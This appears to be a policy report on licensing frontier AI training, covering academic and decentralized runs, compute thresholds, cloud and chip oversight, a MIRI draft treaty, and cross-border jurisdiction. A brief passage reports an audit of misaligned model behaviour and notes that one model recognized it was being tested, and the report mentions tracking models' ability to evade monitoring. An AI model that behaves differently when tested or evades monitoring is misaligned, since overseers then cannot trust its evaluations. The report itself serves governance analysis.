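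Supporters of an exemption argue that academic and open projects are too far behind the leading companies to be dangerous. They also argue that openness helps science and lets outsiders find problems, that the cost of a license would favor large firms, and that some constitutions protect academic research. The claim that these projects are far behind is the easiest to test.

In December 2025, Epoch AI found the largest decentralized runs to be about 1,000 times smaller than the largest runs by companies. But decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, and the companies' runs about fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20/5 = 4 each year, and the time to close it would be

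t = ln 1,000 / ln 4 ≈ 5.0 years

which means the end of 2030. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, a figure that fits a gap of about 2,000. The answer is much more sensitive to the growth rate than to the size of the gap. If decentralized runs grew only tenfold a year, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take ten years, and if they grew fivefold it would never close.

Decentralized training runs seem to have grown more slowly in 2026. If they had kept growing 20-fold a year from the size of Consilience, Nous Research's 2025 model, they would have reached about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that, though Teutonic-I may have used more.

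Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects will catch up this decade, mainly because they would struggle to assemble enough machines. Covenant AI's network was then doing about 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, some 300 times fewer than a leading data center could. Folding@home, the volunteer protein project, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak, by Epoch AI's figure, which is twice the one Long uses. Running at that speed for 100 days would give

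2.43 × 10^18 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That would be comparable to the training of GPT-4, and twice the European systemic-risk threshold. It would not match the leading models of 2025.

Bitcoin suggests that a network could grow larger by paying its participants. Bitcoin's network makes about 943 quintillion guesses a second at the puzzles that secure the currency. One mining company put the cost of each quintillion guesses a second of capacity at $30 million, including buildings, so the whole network would cost about $28 billion to build. Epoch AI estimates that this much money could buy an AI data center large enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But this compares only costs, and an organizer would have to persuade investors to buy AI chips for such a network.

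From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold and that fast growth could last three to six years. But by its own figure of 20-fold growth a year, the period would be shorter, because runs would reach a 50-fold limit in about 16 months and a 5,000-fold limit in less than three years. Even then they would be about 20 times smaller than the largest company runs, which would have kept growing. The world has far more AI chips than any one data center holds, and many are idle at times, but Epoch AI does not expect a decentralized project to get access to more than a fraction of them.

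The premise about distance therefore holds for permissionless runs, at least for a few years. It is weaker for public consortia, which don't have to recruit strangers or send updates over home connections. Apertus used about 13 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and a government that wanted a larger model could give the project more time on a supercomputer it already owns.

### Why a gap in compute can mislead

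Epoch AI measured its gap against xAI's Grok 4, and other leading models may have needed less computation. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders had generally guessed too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many had used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. The totals include reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

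These Claude models used at most 16 times as much training compute as Apertus, 40 times as much as Marin's 2026 model and about 210 times as much as Covenant-72B. The ratios could be much lower, because each Claude model could be well below 10^26. However, "most" does not cover every model, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more. He guessed about 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0.

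Compute can also exaggerate the difference in what models can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. A simple way to express this is

E = C × A

where C is the computation in a run, A is the efficiency of the training methods relative to some baseline, and E is the computation that an equally good model would have needed with the baseline methods. If A triples, a developer can make the same model with a third of the computation. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 gave leading companies a gain of about that size.

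A small developer does not have to catch up with the frontier to become dangerous. It only has to reach whatever level of ability is dangerous, and the leading companies may pass that level years earlier. Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP to acquire some dangerous ability with today's methods, and that published methods become three times as efficient each year. A run the size of Apertus would reach that level in

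ln 16 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years

and one the size of Covenant-72B in just under five, even if neither kind of project ever got more computers. The rate is an assumption, but with any steady progress an exemption that is safe when governments sign a treaty will later cover models as capable as those that worried them.

Reinforcement learning makes the main training run an even poorer guide to a model's capability. Kaplan compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training, and by an internal index that combines many capability tests. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the companies measure loss on different text and that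 the index scores come from different test settings. This affects comparisons between companies more than those among the three Claude models. An academic group could make similar gains by adding reinforcement learning to an open model that someone else paid to pretrain.

The gap may also be wider than the compute figures suggest. Some methods help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers in which a mixture of experts makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A small project that copied a company's methods might therefore gain less from them than the company does. The project would also have to know what the methods are, and companies keep their best ones secret.

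The final training run is only part of what a company spends. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and synthetic data. A consortium with a grant for one run cannot try hundreds of variations first. This probably makes surprises from small projects less likely for now, but they would become more likely if companies or universities published what they learned from their experiments.

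Distance is therefore a reason to exempt small training runs, whoever does them, but not to exempt a university whose run is as large as a company's.

### Openness as a reason for exemption

Open projects give outsiders far more to examine than companies do. Anyone could estimate the computation used to train Marin's model from its published size and data, while specialists' estimates for Claude were wrong until Anthropic corrected them. Researchers can also repeat an open project's training, look for flaws in its data and test ideas about safety on its intermediate checkpoints, which few of them could do with a company's model. An exemption would keep this work going at places that might give it up if they needed permission.

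Openness also creates risks that inspection does not remove. Outsiders may find a dangerous flaw only after thousands of people have downloaded the model. An open project also publishes its methods along with its weights, which raises A for everybody, including developers who hide from the authority. backslashN raises this worry about Plan A, a proposed international agreement under which developers would share their algorithmic progress. The proposal assumed that governments would monitor every cluster large enough to misuse the shared methods. If a frontier model needs less computation than expected, some unmonitored clusters may also be large enough.

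Defenders of openness can reply that companies' methods leak anyway, when employees change jobs or rivals study a finished model, and that secrecy mostly keeps these methods from researchers who would use them for safety. That may well be true of ordinary methods, but it is less plausible for a complete recipe with working code, which saves an imitator months of work.

A licensed project can still be open. Reed College's reactor is licensed, and its researchers can still publish. A licensing authority could let a project publish its plans, code and most of its data, and restrict only the weights of a model that failed a safety test. Closed developers are also becoming somewhat easier to examine, since Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators test unreleased models. Openness is a good reason to inspect a project with fewer visits and less paperwork, but the authority would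 still need the power to refuse a dangerous run.

### The cost of a license

Much of the cost of applying for a license does not depend on the size of the developer. A laboratory with ten employees cannot spread the salaries of lawyers and safety staff over billions of dollars in sales, as a large company can. It may also have plenty of chips but little cash, because donated computing time cannot be used to pay a lawyer. If the rules drive such laboratories out, the remaining firms gain market share and more influence over how the authority interprets its rules.

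How serious this is depends on the threshold. Suppose a license costs $500,000 in staff time, testing and fees. At the prices used above, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs $140,000 to $210,000, so the license would cost more than twice as much as the training. The license would add about 3% to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run and about 0.3% at 10^26 FLOP. A treaty with a low threshold would therefore do real damage to academic research, but a high threshold would mostly affect projects that could cover the license by asking their donors for slightly more.

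Governments can also keep the license requirement and cover the costs of meeting it. They could waive fees for universities and nonprofits, supply standard forms and have a public institute run the safety tests. This help would not prevent delays, however. A consortium with a fixed period on a supercomputer could lose it while waiting for approval, whereas a company can usually reschedule work on its own machines. The authority should therefore have a deadline for deciding on applications, and a grant of computing time should not begin until it has decided.

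### Constitutional protection of research

Some constitutions explicitly protect research. Germany's Basic Law declares science, research and teaching free, Japan's constitution guarantees academic freedom, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires scientific research to be "free of constraint". In the United States, the protection comes mainly from the First Amendment, which covers speech. A university could argue that a government that requires permission to train a model is deciding what the university may study.

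The best American precedent for this argument comes from the 1990s, when the government required a license to export encryption software and counted posting source code on the internet as export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled that the requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, partly because officials had too much discretion and courts had too little power to review their decisions. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first. The panel's reasoning is therefore not binding, though it shows where an AI license would be most vulnerable to a legal challenge.

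Bernstein wanted to publish code that people could read, whereas a training run is closer to operating a machine. Governments license reactors and dangerous pathogens at universities without claiming to control what physicists or biologists may think. In 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetic engineering, including a public register of sites and tougher liability, even where they affected protected research. The judges gave weight to the fact that scientists did not yet fully understand the technology's long-term effects, which is also true of advanced AI.

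A license for training would probably survive a constitutional challenge in both the United States and Germany if it had a clear threshold, published criteria, a short deadline and an appeal to a court. A license for publishing weights is more doubtful in the United States, where no court has settled whether weights are speech. Constitutional protection is a poor basis for exempting universities as such. Germany's constitution protects anyone who does scientific research, including a company's employees, so an exemption based on it would either cover companies too or leave out some people with the same right.

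### Exempting the developer or exempting the run

An exemption can depend on who the developer is, as in New York, or on how large the training run is, as with every compute threshold. A company could try to take advantage of the first kind by working through a university, but that would not exempt a run above a compute threshold.

Suppose the company lets a university use $350 million worth of chips. Thirty of the company's engineers take visiting posts in the computer science department and work with a few professors to train a model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. They publish a paper on it. The company gets the weights three months before anyone else and builds a product on them.

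If all universities were exempt, this run would need no license. New York's phrase "to the extent" lets a regulator argue that part of the work was commercial, but the engineers did do research, and one training run served both purposes. Under the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the recipient would take over its duties. A university could avoid triggering that rule by keeping the right to use the model in teaching.

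European law would apply to the company later. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for a product or service it offers to others. But by then the training is over, and a license is supposed to be granted before training starts. SB 53's definition would apply earlier because it covers whoever "initiated" the training, but a regulator would have to prove that the company did.

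A treaty could limit a university exemption to training runs that the university controls and pays for, and whose results it withholds from donors until everyone can have them. The authority would then have to read the contracts and find out who made the decisions, which is the work the exemption was supposed to save. It would also have to distinguish gifts meant to exploit the exemption from honest ones like Marin's, which left the choice of model to Open Athena's staff.

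If the exemption depends on the size of the training run, the company gains nothing from the arrangement, because someone needs a license for the 2 × 10^26 FLOP run whether a university or a company carries it out. A size rule also treats Stanford and Open Athena alike, and a project doesn't gain or lose an exemption when its staff change employers.

A size test has its own weaknesses. Developers can split a training run among nominally separate modifiers, and a fixed threshold exempts more capable models every year. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan expects a developer could eventually stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use that threshold, so a leading company might eventually fall below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. Apertus and Marin's 2026 model would still be exempt at that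 level, Apertus by a fairly small margin.

A threshold must also count every stage of training. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with more intense reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In an automated audit of misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2, built on the strongest pretrained model of the four, 2.67. This evidence is preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. California's rule adds later training to the total, which avoids giving developers an incentive to shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

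The best answer to small but capable models is a second trigger based on capability tests. The European Commission already has the power to designate a model below its threshold, and Kaplan would have companies track general ability, the ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so an authority would still need a compute threshold to decide who must apply in advance. It could then test the checkpoints of exempt projects and require a license to continue if the results were bad. The authority could test a project like Marin without asking for access, because Marin publishes its checkpoints.

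California may be moving away from exemptions. In November 2026 state officials, advised by Hadfield and three other experts, recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent checks during training and a state power to order a shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement's heading refers to "all AI developers" but its text refers to "companies", so it is unclear whether the recommendations would cover universities and nonprofits. The legislature has not enacted them.

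A treaty could exempt small runs by everyone and, above the threshold, give universities and nonprofits free applications and faster answers. That would meet most of the case for exemption without giving developers a way to avoid the license. Because the threshold would have to fall over time, the treaty should also protect projects already under way. If the threshold fell from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP while a consortium was training a model like Apertus, the run would lose its exemption before it finished. The authority could let the run continue under temporary conditions, such as a safety test before release, unless the checkpoints already showed a dangerous ability.

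## Regulating chips, hosts and publishers instead

Even if a treaty exempts small runs, some large ones may have no one who can hold a license. The organizer may be anonymous behind a pseudonym, or a group whose members have just fallen out. These runs still depend on things that other people own or sell, such as chips, rented servers, storage, a site for publishing the weights and, in paid networks, a way to turn tokens into money. A treaty could place duties on those people whether or not the run has a licensee.

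### Owners of chips and clusters

The owner of a cluster can switch the machines off and knows where they are, who can log in and how much electricity they use, but may not know what they are computing. A university that shares one cluster among a dozen research groups would have to read the groups' code to find out.

American law mostly regulates chips when they cross a border. Exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that the requirement covers those companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). A rule about buyers works even though a decentralized network has no headquarters and may have no legal form, because each contributor who buys a server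 has an address. However, it misses chips that people already own.

Some rules also cover what happens after the sale. Under a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, an exporter that wants to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China must certify that the buyer has shown adequate security procedures. The Chip Security Act, which negotiators were working into the annual defense bill in November, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion, such as location checks or periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, rightly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who expects an audit can move the evidence first, so inspections should be random or at very short notice.

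None of these rules applies to an American university that keeps its chips in the United States. A treaty would have to add a domestic requirement, such as registering every cluster above a certain size and recording who uses it.

### Cloud and storage companies

Cloud companies already collect much of what a licensing authority would want to know. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rates how close each is to working. Cloud companies record which chips each customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected, because they need this information for billing. Software can use such records to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A cloud company can also suspend an account, but it cannot see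 chips in a customer's own building or what the customer rents from competitors.

A 2023 US executive order required cloud companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and to verify the identity of foreign customers. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

Congress has since concentrated on foreign customers. The Commerce Department does not treat renting out chips as an export, so a company barred from buying them can sometimes rent them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to let the department regulate remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). IAPS, a think tank that supports the change, warns in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. A weaker bill, introduced in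 June, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

A treaty would need a duty that covers all customers. Ansari describes a proposal under which a cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at data or code, and issues a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, so a warning at a tenth of that threshold would come at about 700,000. The company could then ask for a license or proof of an exemption. Few customers rent that much, and CoreWeave could have made the same check before Marin's 2026 run.

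Storage companies see less of a training run. During the training of Covenant-72B, Cloudflare's customers would have included roughly two dozen accounts that each uploaded about 2 GB every 21 minutes for three months. The pattern is unusual, but backup software also uploads on a schedule, and the company had no reason to ask. Requiring storage companies to close particular accounts on an authority's order would be much easier to justify than requiring them to search for such patterns, which would mean watching many innocent customers.

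### Sites that host model weights

A hosting site such as Hugging Face sees a model only when somebody uploads it. It knows the account, the size of the files and whatever the uploader writes about the training. It can refuse or delete the model, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded. It can therefore best intervene before the first release, when it could hold back a large model until the uploader shows a license or the result of a safety test.

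The site would have trouble telling which models to hold back. It could estimate a model's parameter count from the file size, but not how long the model was trained. It would have to rely on the uploader's declaration, and an authority could punish a false declaration only if it could find the uploader.

Existing law requires little of hosts that carry AI models. The EU's AI Act places its duties on the developer who uploads a model. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content, and a host that knows about such content and leaves it up can become liable. But the act also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor uploads. If a treaty made it illegal to publish an unlicensed model, people could report one through this procedure, but only after it was online.

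American export law came closer to regulating weights in January 2025, with a rule on models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule covered only closed models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, so it would not have affected a site that hosts open ones. The government has since rolled it back.

### Operators of payment and token systems

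Projects that pay their contributors depend on whoever runs the payments. On Bittensor, validators can see each peer's blockchain identity, scores and earnings, and can stop its rewards, but can't see a name. An exchange that converts the network's currency into dollars usually knows the name, because FATF expects countries to make exchanges identify their customers. An authority could combine the two sets of records to find out who was training a model.

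Those rules do not require anyone to ask what work a token paid for. A treaty could forbid validators and exchanges from handling rewards for a named unlicensed run. An order to exchanges would also do a lot of harm to Bittensor's other projects, since all 128 depend on the same currency. An order to validators could target one project, but some validators are anonymous, and anyone with enough tokens can become one.

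The usefulness of each duty depends heavily on the project.

| Who has the duty | Donated university cluster | Volunteer project | Permissionless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owners | Works well, because the university has the machines and an address | Works if the authority can find the owner, who may be a donor or a member | Each owner can stop only its own machines |
| Cloud and storage companies | No view of machines on campus | Works if the project rents its chips | Can cut off peers that rent, and the storage they share |
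| Hosting sites | Can delay the release | Can delay the release, and may be the only company that knows the project | Weak if every peer already has the weights |
| Token operators | No role | Little, since most of the money is donations | Can remove the peers' reason to take part |

A university cluster is the easiest case. For the permissionless run, the authority would need to impose several of these duties at once, because the run could continue under any one of them alone. Identifying Chroma's pseudonymous maker would have depended partly on luck. If the maker rented the chips from a large cloud company, a customer check would have produced a real name, but if the anonymous donor owned them, only a register of chips would have helped.

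### A draft treaty based on chips and training runs

A treaty could also regulate hardware, regardless of who the developer is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty aims to halt dangerous development, so it is much stricter than a licensing scheme. The United States and China would lead it, and an international technical body would run the monitoring.

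The draft prohibits training runs above a "Strict Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP of training computation. Runs above a "Monitored Threshold" of 10^22 FLOP are "subject to monitoring by the international authority". A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that exist when the agreement takes effect. These thresholds would apply to new runs the size of those described earlier as follows.

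| Training computation | Treatment under the draft | Runs of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Orion-100B, Pluralis's first public run |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | GPT-NeoX-20B, INTELLECT-1, Snowball, BLOOM, Covenant-72B |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception | Marin 32B, Marin's 2026 model, Apertus |

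Chroma would probably fall under the separate limit because its maker started from an existing model, and the draft would ban a training run of its size.

In the middle band, the draft works like a license for a single run. Before training starts, the member state must report all the code and data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve in writing. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints and order a pause if the checkpoints look worrying.

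To enforce these limits, the draft regulates any "covered chip cluster", meaning chips with "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents". States must keep every such cluster in a facility they have declared to the technical body, and they have 120 days to find all the clusters and move them there. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s, running efficiently, would take about a week to reach the Monitored Threshold and two years to reach the Strict one.

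If a donor gave a university 64 H100s, a training run using all of them at the same efficiency would pass the Monitored Threshold in two days and the Strict Threshold in six months. The university would have to declare the cluster regardless of how it planned to use it.

The peers that trained Covenant-72B would also have come under the draft. The project expected each peer to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together have about 18 times the computing capacity of one H100, so each peer's server would count as a covered cluster. A single home computer is far below the limit, but the definition includes chips that "are networked to perform workloads together". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware. By that measure, the 1,700 graphics processors in Pluralis's first run would equal 170 to 570 H100s, and the network would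 be a covered cluster even though the run was small enough to need no approval.

### What the draft gains and what it costs

Under the draft, a developer's legal form would hardly matter. Each state promises not to permit runs above the limit by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which covers a company, a chat group and one person with a pseudonym. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, a licensing authority would have had to decide whether Dare or Steeves was now responsible, while inspectors at the data centers would only have needed to know whether the chips were training. Under the draft, the authority would also not have to prove a motive, because anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

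It still matters somewhat who is in charge, because somebody has to write the report that comes before a monitored run. Open Athena could do this easily, but Teutonic's organizers could not, because their contributors chose their own data and methods. Organizers of a permissionless run would also struggle to get inspectors' approval at every site, because peers join and leave throughout. In practice, the draft would end permissionless training above 10^22 FLOP unless the peers all rented machines in declared facilities and the organizer fixed the plan in advance.

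The largest burden falls on owners who are doing nothing dangerous. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. The revoked American order applied to clusters over 6,000 times as large. The draft defines clusters by capacity, not use, so it would cover one used only for climate modeling. Its examples include "every supercomputer".

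Monitoring would also be far more intrusive than a license inspection. Declared sites must accept continuous checks, which can include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of past computations to check whether the operator described them truthfully. If the technical body cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must turn them off. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger data center and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. A hospital laboratory with confidential patient records might object, even though the draft restricts what inspectors may copy.

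The draft also restricts research, including work on decentralized training that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored sites. The technical body would decide which research to monitor and which to ban, and member states could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. The papers behind Covenant-72B might well fall under these restrictions. In the United States, such a ban would face a stronger free-speech challenge than a requirement to get a license for training.

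Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the hardware limits would not stay effective without such restrictions. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep pace, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than 1 after three, when it would start to cover ordinary people's computers.

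A licensing treaty could use the same method with higher thresholds. If it required a license above 10^25 FLOP and kept the draft's margin of two years, the limit for unregistered clusters could rise tenfold, to 160 H100s. That would exempt most university laboratories, and larger clusters are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think that governments can probably locate sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

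### Whether compute rules can survive decentralized training

All of this assumes that large training runs leave visible traces in hardware. Ball questioned that assumption in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Ball already thought that compute thresholds go out of date, as the later paper with Ramakrishnan also argues, and that cheaper computing would make more and more small developers subject to them.

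Decentralized training also makes a run's full size harder to see, because a developer can spread it over several places. SB 1047 would have required data centers to identify customers who used enough computation to train a regulated model. Ball objected that people who want to avoid such a rule can learn from it how much computation they can use at each site. Ball did not expect leading companies to avoid the rule this way, and was unsure in 2024 whether training could work across data centers with different owners. Covenant-72B has since shown that it can, at a small scale.

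Ball concluded that governments should not assume they can control AI development and should build institutions that can cope with its results. In this view, heavy-handed control would drive developers underground.

Kryś and colleagues reply that the new methods change where the chips can be but not how many a developer needs. Whoever has the most chips will still be ahead, so export controls remain useful. They suggest that governments also consider controlling the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of chips' memory. Memory accounts for nearly half the cost of some of the most advanced chips.

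The two sides can both be right because they partly address different questions. Ball asks whether a regulator can see how much computation a run uses, while Kryś and colleagues mainly show that computation is still scarce and valuable. Export controls work by keeping chips out of a country, which doesn't require anyone to know what the remaining chips are doing. Licensing does require that knowledge, so Ball's objection is a bigger problem for licensing than for export controls. Kryś and colleagues accept much of the objection and warn that customer checks and monitoring are not improving fast enough.

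Better hardware may arrive too late to solve the problem. Ansari rates physical inspection, export controls and cloud records as usable now. The tools that would help a treaty most are the least developed, including chips that count their own operations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to get into sufficient use, which would be between late 2031 and 2034. By then decentralized training may have improved, and more countries may be able to make advanced chips without the treaty's safeguards. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, governments lose their leverage over chip manufacturing by about 2032. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so the dates are rough, but they explain why MIRI's draft relies heavily on inspectors and declared sites.

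*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, warns that developers could arrange training runs to stay below monitoring thresholds. It recommends countering this with whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on both the memory and the computing capacity of unregistered clusters.

MIRI has already added a memory limit to its draft. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) also relies on the initial search for existing chips, legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers, and short-notice inspections. The paper considers a large secret operation very unlikely to survive all these measures, because too many people would know about it. That judgment comes from the organization that wrote the draft, and nobody has tested the measures together.

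Governments could begin with whistleblower protection and forensic accounting, which need no new hardware and would also help enforce an ordinary license. Chip tracking will take longer, and each chip people buy before it starts adds to the number that inspectors will have to find by other means.

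## Which country would license a cross-border project

Treaties bind states, so each member of an AI treaty would have to license the people and organizations connected with that state. If a company trains a model in its home country, the responsible state is clear. A training run on pooled computers may have its coordinator in one country and the computers in a dozen others. Unless the treaty defined which connections count, such a project might need a license from every country involved, or from none.

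### How a state can be linked to a project

Registration is the easiest link to check. A state can license an organization registered under its laws and hold its officers responsible. But a coordinator can choose where to register, much as shipowners register vessels in countries with low fees and light rules. There is no such link if the coordinator never registered anywhere, which may have been true of Covenant AI.

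A state can also question and fine contributors who live there, but it first has to find out who they are, and they may use machines in another country. If someone in Brazil rents a server in Finland, the person is under Brazil's jurisdiction but the server is under Finland's.

A state where some of the chips are located has the most direct control, since it can send inspectors or order a data center to switch the machines off. However, it may see only a small part of the training run.

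A state can also regulate the release of a model to people on its territory, which is how the European Union's AI Act reaches foreign developers. The European Commission counts making a model available for download as placing it on the market. A developer can partly avoid the Act by ruling out use of the model in the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead. Release comes too late to trigger a license that is supposed to precede training.

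### A run in fourteen countries

Suppose a treaty requires a license for training above 10^25 FLOP, and a Swiss foundation coordinates a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days. The run has 24 peers, two in each of twelve other countries. Each peer runs about 290 H100 chips at 40% of peak speed, and its owner lives in the country where the chips are. The peers exchange updates through a storage company in Ireland. Switzerland, Ireland and nine of the peers' countries have joined the treaty, but the other three have not.

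This run would use 50 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, far more than independent contributors are known to have pooled so far.

| Link | States that could claim the project | Treaty members among them | When no member could claim it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's registration | Switzerland | 1 | The coordinator never registered, or did so outside the treaty |
| Contributors' homes | The twelve peer countries | 9 | All the contributors live outside the treaty |
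| Location of the chips | The twelve peer countries | 9 | Each state counts only the computation on its own territory |
| Location of the storage | Ireland | 1 | The peers send updates directly to one another |
| Release | Every country where people can download the model | All | The foundation keeps the model private |

Each peer country's share is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, as are the shares of Project Tapestry's partners. If each state counted only the computation on its own territory, none would require a license.

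If instead any one link is enough to require a license, the foundation would need eleven licenses before it could start training, and the authorities might set conflicting conditions. One might ask for copies of the unfinished model to test, while another forbids sending them abroad. After the release, every other member could make demands too.

### How the space treaties divide responsibility

Space law has the same problem, because a company in one country can buy a launch from a second country at a site in a third. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies (United Nations, 2002). It requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for private activities. This is close to a licensing duty, but the treaty doesn't define which state is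 the appropriate one. An AI treaty that copied the phrase would leave Switzerland and the peer countries to argue about which state that is.

Article VII makes states liable for damage, but *Outer Space Liability for Damages* points out that it has no explicit connection to the responsibility in Article VI. The more precise Liability Convention of 1972 defines a "launching State" as one that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so one satellite can have several launching states. They are liable for damage it causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight even without fault, but for damage in space only if they were at fault.

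When states launch a space object together, they are jointly and severally liable, so a state whose people suffer damage can demand full compensation from any one of them. The state that pays can then seek contributions from the others. The launching states may agree in advance how to share the cost, but their agreement doesn't limit what the injured state can claim. A country that only provides the launch site counts as a full participant.

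Suppose the model from the Swiss foundation's run caused $1.2 billion of damage in a country that took no part in the run. If hosting a peer were treated like hosting a launch, that country could claim the whole sum from any of the nine treaty members with peers, though each had hosted only a twelfth of the computation. If the twelve peer countries were supposed to split the bill equally, the members would also have to cover the $300 million that the three non-members had no duty to pay. Such a rule would give governments a strong reason to find out what their data centers are used for. It might also lead a cautious government to ban all contributions to pooled runs, including harmless ones.

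The Registration Convention, which took effect in 1976, requires states that jointly launch a space object to "jointly determine which one of them shall register the object". Under the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space. That state also gives the United Nations the names of all the launching states, the date and place of launch, the orbit and the object's general function, for a public register. The convention sets no deadline for choosing the state and has no fallback if the launching states disagree. It also allows the registering state to report after the launch, "as soon as practicable", whereas an AI license would have to be issued before the licensed activity began.

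An AI treaty could borrow this separation between liability and control. An injured country could claim compensation from a country with any of several links to the project, while a single state supervised it. Continuing supervision also suits training because developers can change the settings in the middle of a run, as Covenant AI did. Another useful provision calls for countries with tracking facilities to help identify an object that has caused damage. The AI equivalent would require countries whose cloud and storage companies hold records of a run to help identify the peers.

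The comparison with rocket launches fails because the participants in a launch are easier to identify. A rocket leaves from one visible place at a known time, and the few organizations involved have usually signed contracts months earlier, so governments can work out in advance which of them are launching states. A decentralized training run lasts for months, and peers join and leave throughout. A country could become a participant on day 60 because one resident had joined, and its government might never find out, since small computing sites are hard to detect.

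A satellite is also a single object that one state can supervise while it stays in orbit. A state that registered a training run could supervise the training, but it would have little control over the model once other people had copies. Proving who caused the damage would also be harder. If somebody modified a released model and used it in a crime, the launching states of the original run could reasonably argue that they were not responsible.

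### The EU's authorized representative

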